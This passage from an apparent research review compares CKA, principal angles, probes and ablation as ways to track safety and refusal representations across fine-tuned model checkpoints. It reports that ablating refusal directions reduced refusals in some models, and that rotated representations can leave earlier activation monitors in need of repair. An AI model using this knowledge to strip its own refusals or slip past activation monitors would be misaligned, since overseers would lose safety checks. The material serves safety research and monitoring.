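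| Refitted probe | Can a linear classifier still recover the property? | Labelled prompts and the later checkpoint's activations | A rotation; whether the model uses the information |
| Ablation | Does behaviour depend on this direction? | New answers from the model with the direction removed | Other directions that could produce the same behaviour |

In the noise example, CKA is 0.99 but the refitted probe is at chance, so the model has lost little of its overall representation but all of the safety information. In the rotation example, CKA is 1, the angle is 90 degrees and the refitted probe still works. The information has moved, so a monitor fitted before the rotation needs repair. If all three measures are steady but refusals fall, ablation can help show whether the model has stopped using the direction.

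CKA requires little enough compute to run at every layer of every checkpoint, so one sensible use is to find layers that deserve closer study. A low score is a reason to look for outliers and refit the probes, but the safety tests are still needed when the score is high.

### No direct comparison on safety checkpoints

A search in late 2026 found no study that measures CKA and principal angles on the same safety representations at the same checkpoints and tests which one better predicts behaviour. Two studies use both measures but apply them to different things.

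*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) compared Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. CKA between every pair of models was higher than in any run with shuffled prompts. But the models differed in which layer best separated the two classes and in which direction controlled refusal. Ablating the leading principal component reduced refusals most clearly in Llama, while ablating the difference-in-means direction did so in Qwen. None of the tested directions had a clear effect in Gemma. Models can therefore arrange harmful and benign prompts similarly even when the same type of ablation affects their refusals differently.

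The study measured principal angles only within single models. In five of eight models, the difference-in-means direction was within 20 degrees of a five-dimensional subspace in which activations varied much more than in the base model. In another, Starling-LM-7B, the angle was 77 degrees. These angles measure how well two extraction methods agree, so they can't be compared with the CKA scores.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) comes closer to a comparison over training, although it doesn't study safety. K fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca with LoRA and reports CKA scores of 0.935 to 0.999 between the original and fine-tuned activations. K also trained sparse autoencoders on the change in activations. The principal angles between their 256 leading directions and those of autoencoders for the base model averaged 74 degrees.

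These results are compatible because the angles compare the directions of the change with those of the original activations, while the CKA scores compare the activations before and after the change. A small change can point in new directions and leave most of the activations' arrangement intact. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 3,584-dimensional activation space would also have an average angle of about 77 degrees, so 74 degrees is close to chance. On K's test prompts, the fine-tuned models gave the same outputs as the original, so the large angles didn't correspond to any visible change in behaviour.

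Researchers can also combine the two measures by projecting activations onto each subspace and computing CKA between the projections. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives random baselines of 88.7 degrees for the average angle and up to about 0.2 for CKA in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Perpendicular subspaces can still have a high CKA, because features along perpendicular directions may rise and fall together across prompts.

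Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral models would suit a direct test because plain fine-tuning and supervised replay rotated the refusal direction about equally but had opposite effects on ASR. Corrected CKA, computed separately on harmful and harmless prompts, might distinguish the two methods. If it did so across seeds and other models, CKA would add information the angle lacks. CKA would still need to predict ASR better than a simple count of refusals on the same prompts.
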